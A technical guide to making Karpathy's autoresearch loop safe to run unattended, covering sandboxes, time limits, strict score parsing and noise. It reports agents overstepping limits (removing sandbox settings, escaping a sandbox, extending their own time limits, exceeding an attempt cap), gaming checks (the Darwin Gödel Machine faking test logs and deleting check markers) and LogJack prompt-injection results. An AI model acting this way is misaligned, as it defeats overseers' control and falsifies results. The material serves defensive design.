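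Some network access is hard to avoid during set-up, because `prepare.py` has to download the training data. The cloud version of OpenAI's Codex handles this by splitting each task into two phases. The first can install software from the internet and use secrets such as passwords. The system then removes the secrets, and the agent works in the second phase, which is offline by default. Autoresearch already separates data preparation from training, so the same division is easy to make.

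The candidate, `train.py`, can stay offline because it doesn't need the internet once its data is in place. The agent loses more without access. Karpathy counted internet access among his agent's advantages over older search methods, and an agent that can't read papers or documentation may have fewer good ideas. OpenAI's rules for its own staff's use of Codex (OpenAI, 2026) take a middle course: the agent can reach a list of expected sites, search the web through a stored cache, and visit unfamiliar sites only with approval. In an overnight loop, nobody is there to give approval, so unfamiliar sites have to be blocked.

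Resource limits mostly guard against ordinary bugs. If a candidate uses up the machine's main memory, the operating system kills processes to free some, and may kill the agent or the controller, which stops the loop for the night. If the candidate's container has a memory limit, the operating system kills only the candidate, and the loop records a crash. A limit on the number of processes similarly contains a bug that keeps starting new ones. Disk space tends to run out more slowly. If a candidate saves a 500-megabyte copy of its model and its successors inherit that line of code, they will write 50 gigabytes over 100 trials unless something deletes the files.

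Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts file and network access but doesn't limit memory, disk space or processes, so the builder has to set those limits on the container. A container's memory limit doesn't cover GPU memory, which is one more reason to run one candidate at a time.

The sandbox has to be in place before any of the candidate's code runs. Even a quick check that a Python file loads has to happen inside it, because importing the file runs its top-level code. *MuninAI*, a system for research groups, therefore keeps its sandbox active from the first import.

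Some common file formats for saved models can run code when opened, so the model should stay in the trial container during scoring instead of moving to the scorer's. The two containers need a private link to each other but no internet connection. The controller deletes the trial container after scoring, so a candidate can't save the validation text for a later trial to train on.

### Code that removes its own limits

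All these limits have to be outside the code that the agent edits. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 for 10,000 improvements to a program that improves code. About 0.4% of the results dropped or bypassed the program's sandbox setting, with or without a warning against doing so. GPT-4 could do this because the setting was a line in the program it was editing. Where comments in the new code mentioned the change, they gave a reason such as efficiency.

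That rate was measured on single edits by an old model. A loop can make a rare edit permanent. Zelikman and colleagues saw this happen with a budget for how often the program could call the language model and the scoring function. When they didn't strictly enforce the budget, most of the generated programs stayed within it at first, but those that exceeded it scored better, so the loop selected them. A memory limit written into `train.py` could disappear in the same way, because a candidate without it could train a larger model. If that lowered `val_bpb`, every later version would inherit the change.

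Newer models can do much more than change a setting. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a network-restricted sandbox and taken solutions from another company's servers while pursuing a score on a test of hacking ability (OpenAI, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* (2026) describes tests that same month in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access.

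Both tests used hacking tasks and ran with some of the developers' safeguards reduced or switched off, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent would do this while tuning a training script. They are still good reasons to keep the sandbox software up to date and to run the loop on a machine that holds nothing valuable.

### Instructions in the log

After a trial, and especially after a crash, the agent reads text the candidate printed. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, so a sentence in a log can influence it as if the user had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Willison describes work by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell suggesting that models rely more on the style of a passage than on the labels marking its source.

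In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) measured how often models tried to run commands planted in cloud-computing logs. Shah asked eight models to investigate and fix problems, and tested each model five times on each of 32 planted commands. The test software intercepted every command before it could run. Llama 3.3 70B tried to run the planted command in 86.2% of trials, GPT-4o in 52.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. When the prompt told the models to report their findings without carrying out any fixes, Llama's rate fell to 30% and every other model's was below 2%.

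Filters that scan text for injected instructions hardly helped. Google's filter missed all 32 commands planted in logs and Microsoft's caught one, although both detected the same commands outside a log. Shah attributes the misses to the surrounding timestamps and error messages, which make a command look like routine advice.

The experiment's most relevant result for autoresearch is that Llama tried to run dangerous commands in 44% of the trials with harmless logs, some of which described repairs that someone had already made. An agent can therefore do damage by acting on a log even when nobody is attacking it. In autoresearch, most of the log comes from code the agent wrote, but it can also include other people's words, from a library's error messages or training text that the candidate prints.

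Current models seem to resist injection much better. Willison reports an evaluation, commissioned by Anthropic, in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. But those models were running in auto mode, and a loop with every check disabled doesn't have that protection. Willison also wants more independent confirmation.

An agent can even add instructions of its own. During a long session, it summarizes its earlier work and continues from the summary. OpenAI found that a model in training had ended one such summary with invented instructions under which it didn't answer to corporations or governments. The model continued its task as before, and OpenAI saw such invented instructions only extremely rarely. An easy precaution in an overnight loop is for the controller to supply the original `program.md` again after each summary.

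The controller can also limit what the agent reads from the log. After a successful run, it can pass on only the numerical score. After a crash, it can add about the last 30 lines of the error message. Shorter extracts also reveal less about the validation data, which would have helped against the memorised verse numbers that Askarbekuly and colleagues found. But the cause of a crash may appear before those lines, so the agent will sometimes give up on an idea it could have repaired.

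*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends labelling such text as untrusted and stripping out anything that resembles an instruction. Labelling takes almost no effort, but Shah's results with filters suggest that stripping would miss many instructions. Limiting what the agent can do is more dependable, and it is Shah's first recommendation. An agent that follows a bad instruction inside a well-made sandbox can spoil `train.py`, but the loop can restore that file.

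### Wrong scores from contained programs

A sandbox limits what an edited program can access, but the program can still get a false score without accessing anything it shouldn't. In one of Zelikman and colleagues' tasks, a program returned its predictions in an array of the wrong shape, and the scoring code calculated an accuracy of more than 1,000% instead of reporting an error. Running that program in a container would have produced the same score.

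*Infinity Machine* (2026) reports no escape attempts by its self-improving research agent, which works and is scored in fresh containers. However, two of the scoring programs were exploitable for a full iteration before anyone fixed them.

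## Setting time limits

A sandbox doesn't stop a program that never finishes, so an unattended loop needs time limits as well. There are four kinds, and autoresearch is strict about some and lax about others:

| Limit | What it prevents | In autoresearch |
|---|---|---|
| Training time, counted inside the program | One candidate beats another just by training for longer | Five minutes, excluding start-up and compilation |
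| Hard kill from outside the program | A candidate that hangs occupies the GPU all night | 10 minutes, but the agent has to do the killing |
| Cap on trials, hours or spending for the whole loop | The loop keeps costing money after it has stopped finding anything | None |
| Cap on attempts to repair a crash | The agent spends hours on one broken idea | "A few" attempts, at the agent's discretion |

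Karpathy's estimate of about 12 trials an hour leaves little time for anything but training. Start-up, compilation, scoring and the agent's work can lengthen a trial to seven minutes, which reduces the rate to eight or nine an hour. One user, writing for O'Reilly, had 40 trials to read in the morning instead of 100.

### Who holds the clock

The five-minute limit is a constant in the protected `prepare.py`, but the training loop that enforces it is in `train.py`, so an edit there can change the limit without touching the constant. A bug that makes a step hang can also defeat the limit, because the loop checks the time only between steps.

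Under `program.md`, the agent should kill any run that passes 10 minutes and treat it as a failure. This rule is advisory and depends on the agent's tools reporting time correctly. ConnectOnion (2026), which makes software for building agents, found that its shell tool stopped a two-hour command after 10 minutes and returned the error as ordinary text, so the agent treated the command as finished.

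The outer timer therefore belongs in the controller, which should record a killed trial as "timed out", with no score. *The Autoresearch Contract*, a design for a similar loop with a 60-second budget, combines an inner and an outer timer. The program stops training after 54 seconds and uses the remaining 6 seconds to score and print the result. If it is still running after 75 seconds, the outer timer kills it. The outer limit is 15 seconds longer than the budget because a kill at exactly 60 seconds would destroy the results of legitimate candidates that were slightly late.

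Killing a program can also fail. Linux's standard `timeout` command first sends a signal that a program can ignore. According to the Arch Linux manual, it forces a kill only if the user sets an extra option, and in one mode it leaves the program's child processes running. *When gtimeout Doesn't* (2026) describes a project that ran eight coding agents at once, each with a 90-minute limit. Over 28 rounds, the timer failed four times to kill an agent that had hung, apparently while waiting for a network reply. A separate monitor caught each one within 10 minutes.

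Deleting the candidate's whole container avoids these problems. The agent needs its own monitor, which could restart it if, say, no trial has begun for 20 minutes.

### The AI Scientist's time limit

The best-known example of an agent tampering with its own time limit is The AI Scientist, a system built by the company Sakana AI and academic researchers. It came up with machine-learning experiments, wrote and ran the code, and wrote papers about the results. Lu and colleagues (2024) report in *The AI Scientist* that when experiments exceeded the time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

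Lu and colleagues call this creative but see implications for AI safety. Programmers often raise a time limit that turns out to be too short, so an agent trained on their code may simply be doing the same when it gets a time-out error. Either way, a limit the agent can't change prevents it from giving itself more time. Lu and colleagues recommended strict sandboxing.

At least one later system didn't follow that advice. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a more developed AI Scientist and still reports minimal sandboxing and edits to the time limit. In *Closing the empirical loop* (2025), which describes agents that run studies with human participants, the coding agent sets its own time limit up to a fixed ceiling. This is sensible for statistical analysis, where some calculations need longer than others. It wouldn't suit training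 runs in autoresearch, because a candidate with a longer limit would usually get a better score.

### Limits on the whole loop

Under `program.md`, the agent must never stop or ask whether to continue. That works for a single night because a person ends the run in the morning. Over a 60-hour weekend, the same agent could complete 500 or 600 trials and run up charges throughout, even if it found its last improvement on Saturday.

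Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, used a similar loop to build medical-imaging models from doctors' requests, but limited it to 30 runs of up to 30 minutes each. The agent could stop early only after 15 runs, and a run that exceeded its time limit counted as a failed attempt. A full search on two GPUs takes about 30 GPU-hours, so the maximum compute is known before it starts.

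Zhao and colleagues put these rules in files that the agent reads, so the cap on runs was advisory, and an agent can exceed such a cap. In *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations*, Suwannik (2026) describes telling Claude Code to make up to 20 attempts to beat a published result. In one of 11 projects, it hadn't succeeded by the 20th attempt. It titled that attempt's plan "Final Comprehensive Approach", then continued to 38. Suwannik thinks the agent put the performance goal above the cap. A controller that counted attempts and blocked the 21st would have stopped it.

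A cap on trials should count those that fail. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that adapts autoresearch to nine efficiency goals, allows each search 100 trials and counts each one as soon as it starts on the GPU. Otherwise a search could keep using GPU time on trials that crash without getting closer to its limit. The benchmark's results also show how hard it is to choose the cap. On one goal, four search methods reached the same best result after 12, 39, 50 and 99 trials, so a cap of 20 would have stopped three of them before they reached it.

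A spending cap has to account for the model's price. The experiments in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) capped spending at $5 per run with a cheap model. For two more expensive models, the researchers raised the cap to $20 and extended the time limit on one benchmark from 12 hours to 36.

The cap on repairs can be low. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) reports that the AI Scientist had up to five attempts to get each experiment working, yet five of 12 ideas still failed. The system often cycled through flawed versions of the same code, so more attempts would probably have achieved little. Repairs also take longer when the crash comes late. If a candidate trains for five minutes and crashes during scoring, five repair attempts take as long as five ordinary trials. Two or three attempts seem enough to fix a typing mistake. If they fail, the controller can restore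 the incumbent. `train.py` already saves some time by stopping a run whose training loss rises above 100 or is no longer a number.

### What five minutes of training favours

A candidate's score depends on how much the model learns from each training step and on how many steps it completes within the time limit. Faster code completes more steps, so an edit that only speeds up the arithmetic can lower `val_bpb`. The time limit also favours small models and small batches, because their steps take less time. A batch is the text the model processes before each update of its weights, and in autoresearch it is 524,288 tokens.

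Chen and colleagues' unedited program completed 761 updates in 10 minutes on an A100 GPU, which is about 380 in five. The table shows what two possible edits would do:

| | Unedited | Half the batch | Half the depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per update | 524,288 | 262,144 | 524,288 |
| Layers and width | 8 layers, 512 wide | 8 layers, 512 wide | 4 layers, 256 wide |
| Arithmetic operations per token | 239 million | 239 million | About 47 million |
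| Updates in five minutes | 380 | Up to 760 | Up to 1,900 |
| Tokens processed | 200 million | Up to 200 million | Up to 1 billion |

Halving the batch size means the model updates its weights twice as often while processing the same amount of text. Each update is less reliable because it is based on less text, but early in training the extra updates usually matter more. In the run O'Reilly describes, halving the batch size was the agent's biggest single improvement.

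Halving the depth has a larger effect because autoresearch sets the model's width to 64 times its depth. The model then has half as many layers, each with a quarter of the weights. The arithmetic per token falls to about a fifth, so the model can process up to five times as much text in the same time. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a small model leaves more of the GPU idle. A smaller model also has less capacity to learn from the extra text, and only a trial can show whether the extra text outweighs the lost capacity.

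*Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (Chavarro Polania, 2026) measured these effects in 613 runs of a modified autoresearch. Increasing the batch size from 262,144 to 524,288 tokens made `val_bpb` worse by 0.185 after two minutes of training, 0.082 after five and 0.035 after 10. Using eight layers instead of six made it worse by 0.111, 0.057 and 0.018 at the same three times. The two-minute figures come from one run per configuration and the others from five. An agent limited to two minutes per run would therefore see a large advantage for smaller models and batches, but most of that advantage would disappear in 10-minute runs.

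A faster GPU has much the same effect as a longer time limit, because it fits more steps into five minutes. The best configuration can therefore change with the machine. Chavarro Polania ran four configurations on a Windows machine with an A100 GPU and on a Linux machine with an L40S. The configuration that scored best after 10 minutes on the A100 was the worst of the four on the L40S. The software differed too, so the GPU may not be the only cause. A loop should run on the type of machine that will use the result, and if the machine changes partway through, the incumbent needs a new score. Comparisons between search methods also need matching hardware, which is why *Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared its method with autoresearch on the same type of GPU.

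Excluding some phases of a run from the time limit creates a different problem, because work a candidate does in those phases doesn't count. Autoresearch excludes start-up, compilation and the first few training steps, and Chen and colleagues make similar exclusions. These are fair, since a good model shouldn't lose because it compiles slowly. But an edit that moves useful computation into an excluded phase can improve the score without improving the model's design. An agent might do this innocently, for instance by preparing the data more thoroughly before training starts.

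The outer timer limits how much uncounted work a candidate can do. If an unedited run takes five and a half minutes in total, a kill time of 10 minutes leaves four and a half minutes for extra work, and one of seven minutes leaves one and a half. A tighter limit will reject some legitimate candidates that are slow to compile. The controller can also record the total time of every trial and flag candidates that take much longer than the incumbent. A Carnegie Mellon study described in the next section went further and measured time entirely from outside the program.

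### Whether short-run gains last

Karpathy's changes carried over to a larger model, but other evidence is mixed. Chavarro Polania trained the same four configurations for an hour on the A100, with these average scores (lower is better):

| Configuration | After 10 minutes | After 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Best from a planned set of experiments, 6 layers | 1.089 | 0.984 |
| Best from a keep-if-better search, 6 layers | 1.090 | 0.982 |
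| Intermediate width, 8 layers | 1.096 | 0.975 |
| Control, chosen in advance | 1.140 | 1.002 |

The order of the top three reversed. The eight-layer model has about 50 million weights, compared with 40 million for the other two, and probably needed the longer run to benefit from the extra weights. It also had the best average after 12 and 24 hours on both machines, though from only two runs per configuration. The worst configuration at 10 minutes was still the worst at 60 on each machine. Four configurations are limited evidence, but they suggest that short runs are better for eliminating bad candidates than for choosing among good ones.

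Chen and colleagues took six programs found with 10-minute runs and retrained them for an hour. Four stayed ahead of the unedited program until between 42 and 51 minutes, but by 60 minutes all six were behind, scoring 0.937 to 0.977 against its 0.930 (lower is better). This was partly because the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the weights, had fallen to zero or nearly zero in two of the programs before the half-hour, so they learned little afterwards. The test also put the programs at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the searches had rewarded them for reaching a fixed quality with little compute, not for the best final score.

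Autoresearch's original code avoids this problem by tying the learning rate to the fraction of the time budget used, so a longer run stretches the whole schedule. A reviewer should look for edits that tie the learning rate to a fixed number of steps or seconds instead. Even a schedule that stretches may need a different starting learning rate. In *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?* (2026), a study of models that apply the same layers repeatedly, the best learning rate for the long budget was half the best rate for the short budget.

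Ideas may carry over better than finished programs. Chen and colleagues gave an agent a library of changes from the short searches and let it select, adapt and combine them in a new search with one-hour runs. The resulting model scored 0.911, compared with 0.930 for the unedited program at the same size. Some of that gain could have come from the new search itself, since nobody had tuned the unedited program for one-hour runs. The practical step for autoresearch users is to train both the final version and the original program for the intended length before adopting the changes. If that length is one hour, the two runs take about as long as 20 trials.

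### Dividing time among candidates

A fixed amount of GPU time can be used for many short runs or a few long ones. Chen and colleagues compared run lengths using 20 GPU-hours, with the goal of finding the smallest model that reached a loose quality threshold. With 20-minute runs, the search could test 60 candidates, and it found the smallest model. Longer runs of up to 100 minutes produced larger models with better scores.

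In 1973, Leonid Levin proposed a general way to divide time among programs when a problem's solutions are easy to check. His universal search tries all possible programs in rounds, giving shorter programs more time. In round *k*, every program of length *l* ≤ *k* bits runs for 2^(*k*−*l*) steps. If some program of length *l* solves the problem in *t* steps, the search finds a solution within about 4 × 2^*l* × *t* steps, ignoring the cost of switching between programs. For a 10-bit program that needs 1,000 steps, the limit is about 4 million steps.

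The method works without anyone knowing which program will succeed or how long it needs, and a program that never finishes can't use more than its share of time. But the computation needed doubles with every extra bit of program length, which rules the method out for a file like `train.py`. Autoresearch instead relies on a language model to propose likely edits. Autoresearch also never reaches a point where the problem is solved, because `val_bpb` could always be lower.

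Successive halving is more practical. It gives many candidates a short run, discards the worse half, and doubles the training time for the rest. With eight candidates, the allocation could be:

| Round | Candidates | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| 3 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| 4 | 1 | 40 | 40 |

This takes 160 minutes, half the time needed to train all eight for 40 minutes. Each round starts training from the beginning. Continuing the earlier runs would reduce the total to 100 minutes, but autoresearch's learning rate falls to zero by the end of a run, so a finished five-minute run isn't equivalent to the first half of a 10-minute run.

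Successive halving fails when early scores are misleading. Cutting Chavarro Polania's four configurations to two after 10 minutes on the A100 would have discarded the eight-layer model, which performed best at 60 minutes. Hyperband, an extension of this method, reduces the risk by repeating the process, sometimes with fewer candidates and longer first runs. Chavarro Polania didn't test Hyperband. Either method would require changing autoresearch, which compares each candidate with a single incumbent and discards the loser after one five-minute run.

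## Reading the score strictly

After each run, the loop has to get the score from the program's output. Autoresearch has the agent do this. The agent sends everything `train.py` prints to a file, `run.log`, and searches it for the line that begins with `val_bpb:`. If the search finds nothing, the agent treats the run as a crash and looks for the error.

This keeps most of the log out of the agent's context, the text the language model works from. If the unedited program prints a 40-token progress line after each of its 380 or so updates, a run produces about 15,000 tokens of log, while the line with the score has only about a dozen. *Context-Efficient Backpressure for Coding Agents* (Dex, 2025) advises keeping Claude models to about 75,000 tokens of context, which five such logs would fill. That limit is one company's rule of thumb from a year ago, and newer models may handle more, but a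 night of 100 trials would produce 1.5 million tokens of log.

The search also gives the agent a number to compare instead of an impression. Training loss falls in almost every run, including those that end up worse than the incumbent, so a log that shows it falling steadily can make a bad run look like a success.

However, the search doesn't check whether the score is valid. It would also return `val_bpb: nan`, where "nan" means "not a number", the result of an invalid calculation. If the log contained two scores, the agent would have to choose between them.

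### Rules for a strict parser

A parser is code that extracts a value from text. In an unattended loop it belongs in the controller, where the agent can't edit it. For autoresearch it could work like this:

```
before the run:
    create a new log file and write the trial number on its first line

after the run:
    result = "failed"
    if the exit code is 0
       and the first line has this trial's number
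       and exactly one line begins with "val_bpb:"
       and the rest of that line is a number with six decimals:
           if the number is below 0.80: stop the loop and alert a person
           if the number is at most 3.30: result = the number

    if result is a number and result < the incumbent's score:
        pass the candidate to the rule for keeping changes
    else:
        restore the incumbent and log the reason
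```

The exit code is a number that a program returns when it ends, with 0 meaning success. The result starts as "failed" and changes only if the log passes every test, so a case the builder didn't foresee counts as a failure. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes what can happen otherwise. In one benchmark task, an agent read a chapter it was supposed to summarise and stopped without writing anything. The benchmark's validity check marked the empty submission invalid, but the scoring code still gave it full marks.

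The upper limit of 3.30 is based on the score of a model that guesses blindly. Such a model gives all 8,192 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability, so it needs 13 bits per token (2¹³ = 8,192). At about four bytes per token, that is 3.25 bits per byte. A score above the limit is worse than blind guessing and probably comes from a bug.

The lower limit needs more judgement. A limit of 0.80 leaves room for an improvement seven times as large as the one Karpathy's agent made overnight. If a score falls below that, the most likely explanation is that the model can see the tokens it should be predicting, and a person should check the result before the loop builds on it. *Infinity Machine* has a similar rule for edits to its agent's own prompts and tools, and holds unusually large gains for human review.

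The builder also has to record whether a lower or a higher score is better. Zhao and colleagues fixed this direction for each medical task before the search began. In one autonomous run of *Infinity Machine*, the agent wrote a score with the wrong direction, and none of the system's checks caught the error.

The way the comparison is written matters too, because "greater than" and "less than" comparisons with nan are always false. The code above keeps a candidate only if its score is lower, so it would reject nan even without the other tests. A loop that instead keeps a candidate unless its score is equal or higher would keep one that scored nan. It would also keep the next candidate, however bad its score, because the comparison with nan would be false again.

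Ordinary formatting also causes errors. NewReleases' *uditgoenka/autoresearch v1.9.11* reproduces the release notes of a similar tool, whose developers added checks on the extracted score to prevent "garbage-data decisions". Their list of common failures includes "85.2%", "342ms", empty output and output with several lines. Simply removing the units isn't safe, because 1.2s would then look faster than 342ms.

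First Break AI's March 2026 tutorial on Karpathy's project includes a small parser that rightly returns no score unless the program exits cleanly within 10 seconds and prints a labelled line. But the parser takes the first match and reads only digits and decimal points. If an edit made the program print an error of 950 as `9.5e+02`, the parser would read 9.5, making a very bad result look a hundred times better.

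A dry run on the unedited program can expose some of these problems before the session starts. The person compares the raw output with the extracted value, which adds little time because the loop needs a score for the unedited program anyway.

### Ten sample logs

Suppose the loop is on trial 57 and the incumbent's score is 0.982100. The table shows how the strict parser would treat ten logs:

| Case | Trial number in log | Score line | Exit code | Verdict |
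|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better score | 57 | `val_bpb: 0.979412` | 0 | Valid, passes to the rule for keeping changes |
| Worse score | 57 | `val_bpb: 0.984630` | 0 | Valid, but no improvement |
| Missing line | 57 | None, and the log ends with `FAIL` | 1 | Failed: crash |
| Two lines | 57 | `val_bpb: 1.031207` and `val_bpb: 0.979412` | 0 | Failed: more than one score |
| Not a number | 57 | `val_bpb: nan` | 0 | Failed: invalid score |
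| Stale file | 56 | `val_bpb: 0.982100` | 0 | Failed: log from another trial |
| Partial run | 57 | `val_bpb: 0.981544` | 137 | Failed: killed before it finished |
| Cut-off number | 57 | `val_bpb: 0.9` | 0 | Failed: wrong format |
| Impossibly good score | 57 | `val_bpb: 0.031400` | 0 | Failed: stop the loop and alert a person |
| Invented score | 57 | `val_bpb: 0.979412`, a constant typed into the program | 0 | Valid, and wrong |

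A missing score line is the only failure that autoresearch's own search reliably detects. The unedited `train.py` prints `FAIL` and no score when it stops early because of a bad training loss.

A harmless edit, such as an extra evaluation halfway through training, could produce two score lines. Taking the last line would give the right score in that case, but not if another edit made the program finish by printing its best score so far. It is safer to reject the log and tell the agent why. The agent can then remove the extra line and rerun the program, which takes five minutes.

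In autoresearch, starting a run normally empties the old `run.log`. A stale file can remain if the run never starts or if the controller fails to copy the new log out of the container. An old score will rarely beat the incumbent's, which is the best so far, so the loop is more likely to discard a new idea untested than to keep it by mistake. Since the fault is in the loop rather than the candidate, the controller should repeat the trial.

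In the partial run, the program printed a score during training before the outer timer killed it. A Linux program usually returns exit code 137 after a forced kill. The score may be accurate for that moment, but the run broke the time limit.

The truncated number could do the most harm. It might have been 0.984630 before a copying error cut it to 0.9. If the parser accepted 0.9 as the score to beat, every later candidate scoring around 0.98 would look worse, and the loop would revert every real improvement until morning.

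### When the target file prints the score

A log with an invented score is identical to one from a real improvement, so no parser can tell them apart. Autoresearch has this weakness because `train.py` prints its own score. The score can also be wrong by accident, for instance if an edit prints the training loss labeled as the validation score.

First Break AI's tutorial overstates the protection when it says that the agent can't game autoresearch's evaluation because `prepare.py` is fixed. In the tutorial's own example, the agent edits a file that contains both the test points and the line that prints the error, and the only safeguard is an instruction in the prompt not to change them.

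*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to find invented answers after a run. Its software traces each answer to the output of a command, something the agent read, or text the agent typed. An answer is suspicious if the agent typed it and no command computed it. In unclear cases a language model decides, after being warned that printing a constant doesn't count as computing it. The method uses a reference answer to work out which values to trace. Autoresearch has no reference answer, because nobody knows a new candidate's `val_bpb` in advance.

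It is simpler to let the evaluator take the measurement. The evaluator observes what the candidate does and sends the score to the controller through a file or connection that the candidate can't write to. How it does this depends on the score:

| What the score measures | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|
| Quality of predictions | Sends inputs to the model and calculates the score from its outputs |
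| Running time | Starts a clock before it launches the program and stops it when the program exits |
| Size of a model or program | Counts the bytes in the saved file |
| Correctness of ordinary software | Calls the program with stored inputs and compares the results with stored answers |

The strict parser is still useful because a scorer can also crash or return nan, but it now reads the scorer's output instead of the candidate's. The candidate's output can still help with debugging, and the controller can compare the score it prints with the evaluator's. A mismatch is worth investigating but doesn't prove cheating, since Atinafu and Cohen found mismatches in 11 of 240 unprotected control episodes in which the agent had made no edits.

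An evaluator can accurately measure the wrong thing. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* gives an example from CoreWars, a game in which small programs fight each other. The agent's task was to write one strong program. The benchmark ran the fights itself, but each opponent fought 100 rounds in a row, and the agent's program could store information between rounds. The agent wrote a program that tried two ready-made strategies and then kept the one that won more often. This seems a fair response to the test as it stood, but the score was weak evidence of how well the agent could design a single strong strategy. Clearing the stored information between rounds would have brought the test closer to its purpose.

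### The Carnegie Mellon study

Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, ran 1,197 trials with scoring outside the agents' control. The agents used Claude Opus 4.7, and each had a speciality, such as model architecture or the training schedule. After launch, nobody chose experiments, repaired failed runs or changed scores. The agents worked on three training programs:

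- In Parameter Golf, they trained a small language model for up to 10 minutes on eight H100 GPUs. The code and the finished model had to fit into 16 megabytes. The task's official evaluation code calculated the bits per byte.
- In NanoChat-D12, they trained a 12-layer version of nanochat for up to 90 minutes. A protected parser read the CORE score from the log.
- In CIFAR-10 Airbench96, they had to train an image classifier as fast as possible while keeping its average accuracy at 96% or more. The shell script that started the program measured the time.

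| Environment | Starting score | Final score | Change | Trials | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf (lower is better) | 1.0810 | 1.0722 | −0.81% | 900 | 36 |
| NanoChat-D12 (higher is better) | 0.1618 | 0.2244 | +38.7% | 200 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 Airbench96 (lower is better) | 26.36 seconds | 25.15 seconds | −4.59% | 97 | 4 |

Of the 1,197 trials, 45 produced an improvement that was kept and 592 gave a valid score that was no better. The other 560, nearly half, crashed, exceeded a limit or missed the accuracy requirement. A lenient parser could have accepted a score that shouldn't count in hundreds of these trials.

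CIFAR-10 shows this most clearly, because 81 of its 97 trials missed the required 96% average accuracy. One took only 25.1650 seconds but averaged 95.956%. A loop that checked only the time would have kept it. The evaluator removes the time from the record of any trial that misses the accuracy requirement, so the trial can't win, and reports the shortfall to the agents. A later trial kept most of the same settings but shortened the warm-up, the early phase in which the learning rate rises. It took 25.1464 seconds and reached 96.008%. Over 10 runs, each on 10,000 test images, that is only eight correct answers above the required 96,000, so it may have passed by luck.

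Ning and colleagues labeled failures by type, including crashes, oversized files, and time overruns in training or scoring. The labels helped the agents repair good ideas. In Parameter Golf, one candidate scored well but was 2,056 bytes too large, and a later trial saved enough space to make the same idea valid. Failures in the loop's own bookkeeping have a separate label and do not appear in the list of recent results in the agents' prompts. The rules are laxer than the parser above in one respect, because a run whose training exits with an error counts as a crash only if it also lacks a valid score.

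Ning and colleagues calculated the Parameter Golf gain from a public leaderboard score rather than their own run of the starting program, so differences in hardware or software could explain part of it. In NanoChat-D12, an agent replaced a slow part of the model's attention code, and later trials used the time saved to train on more text. The first such trial raised CORE from 0.1695 to 0.2029, the largest single step. This is a real improvement under a 90-minute limit, but much of it came from training on more text rather than from a better model design.

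NanoChat-D12 also has the weakest protection of the three. The agents can't edit the parser, but the parser reads a log produced by code they can edit. Autoresearch has the same gap. Ning and colleagues audited the recorded edits and found none to sensitive evaluator or parser files. They didn't run a version without these protections, so the study can't show how much cheating the protections prevented, if any.

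In their strongest experiment, they removed the shared record of past trials, which contains each idea, its score and any reason for failure. They ran 200 trials on Parameter Golf this way, keeping the same starting program and specialities and the current best score. The agents found three improvements, compared with 16 in the first 200 trials of the main run, and reached 1.0774 instead of 1.0731. None of the three came in the last 125 trials.

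Without the shared record, 61.5% of trials exceeded the 10-minute scoring limit, compared with 19% with it. The best program was already close to that limit, and the agents could no longer see the recent results that would have shown this. Each condition ran only once, so the exact ratio means little, but the gap is large. The result also makes accurate parsing more important, because a false score can cause one wrong decision to keep a change and then mislead every agent that reads it in the record.

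### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that tries to improve itself by editing its own code. Its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out a command and its result as text without running the command. In an example from Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the agent wrote a fake log showing that its tests had passed. The log became part of its context, and the agent later treated its changes as having passed the tests.

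The researchers then asked the system to fix this behavior and scored the result. Whenever the agent really used a tool, its code added special markers to the log. If these markers appeared in text the model had written, the model was imitating a tool call, and the agent lost points. The score was averaged over three programming tasks, with a maximum of 2.0.

Over 150 rounds of editing, one version legitimately reached a score of 1.67. Another scored 2.0 after only two edits, although the model could still invent results. That version had removed the markers the check relied on, despite an instruction not to change them, so the check found no imitations.

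The check failed because it counted the absence of markers as success. A check that defaulted to failure would have required a marker for every real tool call and rejected any log without markers. Even that would work only if software outside the agent wrote the markers, because an agent that can remove markers can also add them.

Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agent while it edited itself. They found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the code was visible, so hiding it helped but didn't prevent the cheating. Sakana AI says the researchers caught the problem because the system keeps a traceable record of every change. A loop that selected versions only by score would have chosen the version that cheated over the one that didn't.

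*Infinity Machine* records tool calls in a part of the system that the agent can't write to, and never relies on the agent's report of what it ran.

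## Deciding whether an improvement is real

Autoresearch accepts any candidate whose `val_bpb` is lower than the incumbent's, so seed noise leads it to keep some changes that aren't real improvements, even when the loop reads every score correctly.

### One hundred edits that change nothing

Suppose an agent makes 100 edits that have no effect on training, such as renaming variables, and each run's score varies randomly around the same average. The loop stores the best score so far and keeps any candidate that beats it. The first edit has a 1/2 chance of beating the unedited program, because the two runs are equally likely to come out ahead. The second edit has to be the best of three runs, which has a chance of 1/3, and the 100th has to be the best of 101. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of false keeps:

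1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101 ≈ 4.2

About two of them come in the first ten trials, because the record gets harder to beat as it falls.

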